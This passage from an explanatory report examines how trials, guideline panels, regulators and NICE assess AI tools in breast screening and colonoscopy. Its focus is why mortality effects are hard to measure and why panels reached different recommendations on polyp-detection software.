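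Registries still miss people who emigrate, and records can arrive late or give the wrong cause of death. Missing the same share of deaths in both arms only makes the result less precise, but missing a larger share in one arm biases the ratio of deaths between them. If 500 women die of breast cancer in each arm, but the records miss 8% of the deaths in the AI arm and 4% in the control arm, the researchers will count 460 and 480, and AI will falsely appear to reduce deaths by about 4%. Such an imbalance is unlikely when both arms use the same registry and nobody entering the data knows which arm a woman was in.

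Registries also leave out much of what matters to patients, such as anxiety after a false alarm. A trial that relies on registries still needs questionnaires for at least a sample of participants.

### What EDITH can show about deaths

EDITH will not be able to show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Deaths are not among its registered outcomes, four years is too short to capture most deaths from newly detected breast cancer, and even 660,000 women are too few to detect a difference in mortality.

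National figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths AI might prevent in a screening trial. About 2.1 million British women have breast screening each year, and it prevents about 1,300 deaths a year, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That is about 62 deaths prevented per 100,000 women screened, or 136 in an arm of 220,000. If AI made screening 10% more effective, it would prevent about 14 more deaths in each AI arm.

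Suppose that two in 1,000 control women, or 440, die of breast cancer within ten years. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 30 deaths between the arms, twice the expected benefit. Detecting that benefit reliably would take about eight million women per arm. At its actual size, EDITH could detect a reduction of about 80 deaths, but to prevent that many, AI would have to increase the existing benefit of screening by nearly 60%.

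If researchers later link the trial to death records, they would therefore almost inevitably find no significant difference in deaths, which should not count as evidence that AI fails to save lives. The comparison could still rule out a large increase in deaths. Any estimate of lives saved will have to rely on linked evidence, based on interval cancers, advanced cancers and what is known about treatment.

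### When the control group gets the tool

Long follow-up becomes harder to interpret once the control group has the tool too. If the NHS adopts AI after EDITH's first results in about 2030, a woman in the control group who had her mammogram in 2029 will have AI-supported screening when she returns in 2032. This will not affect her interval cancer result, which covers the years before she returns. But the number of cancers found in the control group at the next screening, which could help to measure overdiagnosis, will no longer reflect screening without AI.

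If the control group gets AI from the next screening round onwards, any later comparison of deaths would measure the benefit of starting AI one round earlier, not of using it throughout a woman's life. In the example above, AI prevents about six deaths per 100,000 women in each round. Over seven rounds, roughly the number British women are offered, that would be about 43 deaths. The trial would find a difference of at most six, and probably fewer, because AI might catch some of the control group's missed cancers at the next round, while treatment could still work.

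Withholding the tool from the control group for decades would be hard to justify if the early results were good. A compromise is to introduce it at centres in a random order. Some women in the control group would then have another screening round without AI, and every centre would eventually have the tool.

### A plan in stages

Because the most important outcomes appear last, researchers can use early measures to decide whether to continue a trial and later ones to decide whether to recommend the tool. The next table shows such a plan for AI in breast screening.

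| When | What researchers measure | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| First months | Software failures and recalls | Whether to pause and fix a problem |
| End of recruitment | Cancers found, recalls and workload | Whether the tool is promising enough to keep testing |
| Three years after screening | Interval cancers | Whether to recommend wider use |
| Next screening rounds | Advanced cancers and the total number of cancers | Whether to change the recommendation because of overdiagnosis or a lasting benefit |
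| Ten years or more | Deaths, combined across trials | Whether the estimated benefit was about right |

Early results are better at ruling a tool out than at showing that it works. If AI neither finds more cancers nor saves any work, there is little reason to wait three years to count interval cancers. But even if it finds more cancers, patients may not live longer. In UKCTOCS, screening with the blood test led to more early-stage diagnoses but did not significantly reduce deaths.

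Every check also creates a chance of abandoning a good tool because of bad luck. If a useful tool has a 90% chance of passing each of two early checks and an 80% chance of success in the final analysis, its chance of passing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, if the results are independent. Raising the chance of passing each early check to 95% increases this to 72%. The early checks should therefore be lenient, except on safety.

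EDITH already has some of this structure, with detection and recalls first and interval cancers later. The health service might act on the early results without waiting for the later ones. Ministers said in the UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists, which will make early adoption tempting. Zhang reports that the NHS will change its screening only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. Detection and recall rates alone can't establish that, because they don't show whether AI prevents interval cancers.

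## How outcome evidence changes recommendations on use

Doctors and health services have to decide whether to use an AI tool long before anyone knows its effect on deaths. Regulators decide which tools companies may sell, guideline panels advise doctors on whether to use them, and bodies such as Britain's NICE decide whether a health service should pay for them. These decisions can differ widely. Early in 2025, three expert panels considered much the same evidence on software that finds polyps during colonoscopy. One advised against routine use, one made no recommendation and one was in favour.

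### How a guideline panel works

All three panels used GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a standard method for moving from evidence to advice. A panel first writes a question that specifies the patients, the tool, the alternative and the outcomes. It then chooses the critical outcomes, which should carry the most weight in the decision. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) page *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* names three: new bowel cancers, deaths from bowel cancer, and cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy that did not find them. It treats adenoma detection as an important surrogate.

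Next, the panel rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty means how confident the panel is that the estimated effect is close to the true one. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. The panel lowers the rating if the trials had flaws, if their results were imprecise or inconsistent, if unfavourable trials may have gone unpublished, or if the evidence is indirect, such as evidence on a surrogate instead of deaths. The overall rating is normally the lowest rating for any critical outcome, so the evidence for a tool can be rated very low even if it includes dozens of randomised trials.

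The panel then weighs the benefits against the harms and burdens, taking into account what patients value and sometimes what the tool costs. It makes a strong recommendation if it believes almost all well-informed patients would make the same choice. If 95 of 100 such patients would want the software, doctors could use it routinely. If only 60 would want it, the panel would make a weak recommendation. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that a weak recommendation usually means doctor and patient should decide together.

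### What 44 colonoscopy trials measured

The evidence on colonoscopy software includes a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table shows the main results that Bretthauer and colleagues report.

| Patients per 100 colonoscopies | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 36.7 | 44.7 |
| At least one advanced growth found | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| At least one harmless polyp found | 28.8 | 34.0 |

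With the software, doctors found adenomas in eight more patients per 100, but advanced growths in only about one more. The increase in patients with advanced growths was barely statistically significant, and the rise in the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, from 0.12 to 0.13, could be due to chance. Doctors also found harmless polyps in five more patients per 100, and removing these doesn't help the patient.

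In six studies with about 2,000 participants, doctors missed 35% of adenomas without AI and 16% with it. But none of the 44 trials measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer or died of it.

### How a model turned polyps into cancers

The panels estimated the effect on cancer with a microsimulation, a computer simulation of outcomes in many imaginary people. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) simulated ten years in groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*.

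Many cancer models simulate the growth of polyps, with an assumed probability of moving from each stage to the next. According to CORDIS's *Optimising colorectal cancer prevention through personalised treatment with artificial intelligence*, a progress report on the European Commission's research website, this model instead used data that directly linked screening to later cancers. Bretthauer and colleagues describe its main ingredients:

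- A large randomised trial provided the effect of colonoscopy screening on cancer.
- Observational studies provided the range of adenoma detection rates among doctors. The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.
- The trials of the software showed how much AI raises that rate.
- Another observational study showed how many cancers and deaths occurred over ten years among patients of doctors with different detection rates.

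In effect, the model assumes that patients of a doctor who uses AI have the same lower cancer risk that patients of more skilled doctors have had in the past. It also assumes that everyone attends all their screening and surveillance appointments (repeat colonoscopies for people who have had polyps removed).

The next table gives the results per 10,000 people over ten years. Some countries offer colonoscopy to everyone above a certain age, while others first offer a stool test for hidden blood and then offer colonoscopy only to people who test positive.

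| | Screening by colonoscopy | Colonoscopy after a positive stool test |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers without AI | 82 | 582 |
| Cancers with AI | 71 | 577 |
| Difference | 11 fewer (43 fewer to 21 more) | 5 fewer (33 fewer to 15 more) |
| People needing surveillance without AI | 2,645 | 5,226 |
| People needing surveillance with AI | 3,282 | 5,308 |
| Extra people under surveillance per cancer prevented | 57 | 16 |

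The three panels took their figures from the first column: 11 fewer cancers, 2 fewer deaths from bowel cancer and, with slightly different rounding, 635 more people needing surveillance. In the second column, AI prevents about half as many cancers but adds only about an eighth as many people to surveillance. A panel advising a country that starts with stool tests could therefore reasonably reach a different conclusion from one advising the United States, where colonoscopy is a common first test. However, both confidence intervals for cancer include the possibility of no benefit, so the ratios in the last row are very rough.

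### The inputs that matter most

Hassan and colleagues found that the estimates were sensitive to assumptions about how much screening reduces the risk of cancer and how much AI raises the adenoma detection rate. The first matters because better colonoscopy can prevent only the cancers that removing polyps can prevent. In the model, a rise of about eight percentage points in the detection rate prevents 11 of 82 cancers. If the true rise were four points and the benefit were proportional, AI would prevent five or six.

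The link between higher polyp detection and lower cancer rates may not hold for AI. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), clinical experts pointed out that the studies behind this link predate AI. Doctors with high detection rates probably had better technique, which exposes more of the bowel wall and reveals polyps of every size. Software can only mark what the camera shows. The experts worried that the extra polyps it finds are mainly small, and one said that fewer than 0.1% of polyps smaller than 5 mm ever become cancer.

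With AI, doctors found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy, or 2,200 per 10,000 colonoscopies, and about 100 of these were advanced. As a rough calculation, if the other 2,100 were all small and 0.1% of them would have become cancer, removing them would prevent about two cancers. The model's estimate of 11 would then require that about nine of the 100 advanced adenomas would also have become cancer within ten years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the extra advanced adenomas, and the trials are compatible with anything from 100 fewer to 200 more of them per 10,000 colonoscopies.

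The length of follow-up and the number of screenings also matter. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention* describes an earlier American model, with more favourable results, that simulated colonoscopy every ten years from age 50 to 80 and followed people to age 100. Compared with no screening, ordinary colonoscopy reduced cancers by 44.2% and colonoscopy with AI by 48.9%, and AI saved $57 per person screened. A lifetime model allows much more time than a ten-year model for the early removal of a small adenoma to prevent cancer, but it also relies more on untested assumptions.

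### Why the three panels disagreed

The first panel, an international group convened by the medical journal BMJ and the guideline producer MAGIC Evidence Ecosystem Foundation, published its recommendation in Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues' *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025). The American panel explains its reasoning in Sultan and colleagues' *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025). Bretthauer and colleagues wrote the position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE).

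| | BMJ | AGA | ESGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Weak, against routine use | None | Weak, in favour |
| Patients covered | All adults having a colonoscopy | All adults having a colonoscopy | Only those having screening or surveillance |
| Panel | 3 patients, 11 health professionals, 7 methodologists | Specialists and methodologists | ESGE members with expertise in colonoscopy |
| Role of cost | Left for a later version | One reason for making no recommendation | Not among the reasons given |

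Differences in data did not cause the panels' disagreement, and some people worked on more than one of the documents. Sultan, who led the American guideline, also co-wrote the BMJ guideline, and she and Bretthauer both co-wrote the microsimulation. Financial interests do not obviously explain the split between the BMJ and ESGE either. The BMJ panel admitted only people without relevant competing interests, and ESGE let only members with no financial ties to the software vote.

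The panels mainly differed in how they weighed a small, uncertain benefit against a more certain burden. For every 1,000 people screened by colonoscopy, the model predicts that using AI would lead to about one fewer cancer over ten years and about 64 more people under surveillance. Foroutan and colleagues gave more weight to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, while most of the ESGE panel put the chance of avoiding cancer first. Sultan and colleagues judged the trade-off too close and the evidence too uncertain to recommend for or against using AI.

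The BMJ's recommendation against use and the ESGE's recommendation for it are closer than they sound, because both are weak and leave the choice to doctor and patient. The ESGE panel voted 13 to six in favour, so if four members had switched sides, its recommendation would have matched the BMJ's. The panel had agreed beforehand that any recommendation should be weak. Members could vote only for or against, although some might have preferred to make no recommendation, as the Americans did.

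Part of the disagreement is about what patients want. The two statements put to the ESGE vote made opposite claims about whether "most well-informed patients" would want the software. Bretthauer and colleagues say that the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences, so both panels had to infer them. Researchers could give patients the estimates and ask them to choose, which would take months rather than the decade needed to count cancers.

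Larry Kim, who was then AGA's president-elect and had no part in the guideline, told a gastroenterology news outlet that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical" (interview also carried in The Hospitalist, 2025). His own practice group uses the software in its affiliated hospitals but has chosen not to install it in its endoscopy centres.

### Results that could change the recommendations

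The panels' reasons suggest which new findings could change their advice.

| New finding | Panel it would affect most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces cancers in a long randomised trial | BMJ and AGA | Uncertainty about cancer was a main reason not to recommend AI |
| AI does not reduce cancers | ESGE | Its recommendation depends on a possible reduction in cancers and deaths |
| AI finds more advanced adenomas and flat, hard-to-see polyps | AGA | It lists this among the main gaps in the evidence |
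| Most informed patients accept the extra surveillance | BMJ | It gave great weight to avoiding this burden |

A change in surveillance rules could also alter the balance without any new evidence about AI. Much of the burden comes from repeat colonoscopies for patients found to have small adenomas. If new rules no longer required these for patients with one or two tiny adenomas, the figure of 635 would fall. The AGA says that guidance on when to repeat colonoscopies should be reviewed as software increases the number of polyps found.

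Better software might be enough to change the American position. In a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025), Sultan said that current AI finds lesions that are easy to detect, and added, "Before we can recommend everyone use AI, we need version 4.0". That version would help doctors find polyps that are hard to see. A trial could show this within a year or two, but the software's effect on cancer would still be an estimate.

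ACCEPT is the trial most likely to provide direct evidence on cancer. According to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, it will assign about 220,000 people in European and Japanese screening programmes to colonoscopy with or without AI. The registry entry, OmicsDI's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, describes the trial as randomised and lists new bowel cancers and deaths from bowel cancer after ten years among its primary outcomes.

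Under the sample-size formula used earlier for event rates, a trial needs about 98,500 people per arm to detect a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000, so ACCEPT's planned 110,000 per arm would be enough. Detecting the model's estimated fall from 15 to 13 deaths per 10,000 would take about 550,000 per arm. So the trial can probably confirm or rule out the predicted effect on cancer, but not on deaths.

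That calculation applies to people whose first screening test is colonoscopy. For people with a positive stool test, the model predicts a fall only from 582 to 577 cancers per 10,000, and a trial would need about 3.4 million people per arm to detect it. If ACCEPT recruits mainly from stool-test programmes and the model is right, the trial will probably find no significant difference in cancers either.

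ACCEPT's long-term results are also many years away. The trial enrolled its first participant in November 2021 and had reached 10,000 by April 2024. The University of Oslo said recruitment was accelerating as new hospitals joined, but it will have to accelerate greatly to reach the target of 220,000. A participant who joined in 2026 will not complete ten years of follow-up until 2036.

### Evidence since the 2025 recommendations

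Most newer evidence still concerns detection. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026) randomised patients with a positive stool test at three Italian hospitals and analysed 1,009 of them. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 67.6% of patients with AI and 59.8% without it. They found advanced adenomas, the trial's primary outcome, in 21.3% with AI and 20.5% without it. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 4.3 points lower with AI to 6.1 points higher, so the trial does not rule out the small increase seen in the pooled trials.

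Another trial was in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. AI did not significantly improve adenoma detection, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports on a study that counted later cancers. The study used American health records from 2015 to 2019 and from 2022 to 2025, with nearly 1.6 million matched patients in each period. Doctors diagnosed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after colonoscopy in 0.21% of patients in the earlier period and 0.11% in the later one, a fall of 47%.

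AI is unlikely to explain most of this fall. The researchers compared time periods rather than patients examined with and without AI. If doctors used AI in fewer than 47% of the later colonoscopies, it could not have caused the whole reduction, even if it had prevented all of these cancers in the patients examined with it. The lead researcher, Muhammad Ali Butt, said other aspects of practice were changing at the same time and that the data do not show causation.

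Incomplete follow-up is another problem. Someone who had a colonoscopy in December 2025 had not reached the six-month mark when the results appeared in May 2026. If the later colonoscopies were spread evenly over the four years and the records ended in December 2025, researchers could have observed an average of only about 17 of the 30 months in which a cancer would count. Unless they corrected for this, the rate would appear to fall by about 44% even if the true risk had not changed.

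The adenoma figures also suggest that the records were incomplete. They show adenomas in 1.8% of patients in the earlier period and 3.6% in the later one, whereas doctors working without AI in the randomised trials found them in more than a third of patients. Better record-keeping could explain much of the increase between the two periods.

*Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies and found no data on cancers after colonoscopy or on deaths. Its last search was in June 2025, before the health-records study appeared.

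The American association planned to update its guideline within one to two years, so a revision may come by spring 2027. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) has also drafted guidance. ASGE (2026) invited comments on the draft until July 2026, but reviewers had to agree to keep it confidential. The outcomes it announced are mostly rates of polyp and adenoma detection, along with the detection of cancer during colonoscopy. These outcomes can show that doctors find more, but they do not answer the question on which the other three panels disagreed.

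### Why regulators accept less

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated purpose, based on whether the product is reasonably safe and performs as the company claims. Accuracy data can often show this within months, while waiting for cancer outcomes would keep most software off the market for a decade or more. Regulators can also take some reassurance from knowing that a doctor makes the final decision.

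As a result, many tools reach hospitals with little evidence from trials. In the recent census of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States, fewer than 1% had peer-reviewed results from a registered prospective trial. Some of those trials may have measured only accuracy, not patient outcomes, and some may not have been randomised.

The Italian trial, which used a program called GI Genius, illustrates the difference between accuracy and benefit. The program had detected 99.7% of polyps in recorded videos. A program can reach such a figure by marking polyps that an experienced doctor would have seen anyway, but to help patients it has to mark important polyps that the doctor would have missed.

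Bodies that decide what a health service should use or pay for can ask for more than the CE mark, which allows companies to sell medical devices in Europe. NICE assessed ten colonoscopy programs, eight of which had the mark. In March 2026, it said that hospitals could use six of the ten to find polyps and that the other four, including two with the mark, Discovery and ENDOANGEL, needed more research. The trials of Discovery had not shown a statistically significant rise in adenoma detection, and NICE could not judge ENDOANGEL's value for money because it had no price for it.

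NICE also distinguishes between uses of the same program. Four of the six approved programs can predict whether a polyp is potentially cancerous, but NICE limits that function to research. It limits all use in people with Lynch syndrome or inflammatory bowel disease to research too, because most trials excluded them. After LungIMPACT, a body assessing chest X-ray software could similarly advise against buying it only to reorder the reporting queue, and judge other uses separately.

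### Use now, with evidence to follow

NICE has approved the six programs conditionally. Hospitals may use them for four years while the companies collect evidence on the size and type of adenomas found, on cancers after colonoscopy and on how patients' care changes. NICE will check progress every year and then decide whether the programs should become routine. The health service pays for the software, and the companies must arrange funding for the research. NICE also advises hospitals negotiating contracts to remember that the recommendation may change.

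NICE's answer differs from those of the three panels but rests on similar doubts. Its committee was unsure whether the software finds more of the clinically important polyps. NICE's economic model estimated that almost all the programs assessed would save money and improve health, but only by tiny amounts. Each program had only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective at NICE's usual threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year.

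The model also did not fully account for the cost of extra surveillance. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026) prices a GI Genius subscription at £1,500 a month before tax. If a hospital used one unit for 1,500 colonoscopies a year, the software would cost £12 per patient, or £120,000 per 10,000 patients. If each additional person under surveillance had one extra colonoscopy at £500, the 635 extra people in the colonoscopy-screening estimate would add about £318,000, more than twice the cost of the software. The 82 extra people in the stool-test estimate would add £41,000. Fewer cancers would offset some of this cost, but the amount depends on the same uncertain estimates.

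Conditional approval makes sense when a tool seems safe, costs little and is easy to stop using. Patients who might benefit do not have to wait for a ten-year trial, and ordinary use can produce data on far more people than most trials include. This approach works only if the new data can be used to answer the question that made the approval conditional.

Four years may be long enough to learn something about cancers after colonoscopy. In the microsimulation, 34 per 10,000 people develop one over ten years without AI, and 23 with it. If these cancers occur at a steady rate and patients have two years of follow-up on average, about 6.8 per 10,000 people would develop one without AI and 4.6 with it. Detecting that difference would take about 185,000 people in each group. England has 173 registered endoscopy services for adults, so each would need to contribute about 1,070 patients to each group.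 That is feasible if researchers can collect the outcomes from cancer registries.

Finding a fair comparison is harder. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* says well-conducted randomised trials are the preferred evidence on whether a tool works better than the alternative, but allows other methods. NICE's earlier draft included an observational study that would record how many patients entered surveillance and how many later developed cancer. Without a randomised comparison group, such a study could be as hard to interpret as the American health-records study. The companies are also responsible for collecting data on their own products, which gives them a reason to prefer a design likely to favour those products.

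Hospitals could reduce this problem by randomising the days or rooms in which they use the software during the four years. If every hospital introduces it without randomising, the best opportunity for a comparison will have passed by the time NICE reviews its decision.

After the MASAI trial, health services must decide whether to introduce AI-supported reading in breast screening now or study it further. Many Swedish regions are already introducing it, while England is expanding its use within the EDITH trial, which keeps a control group.
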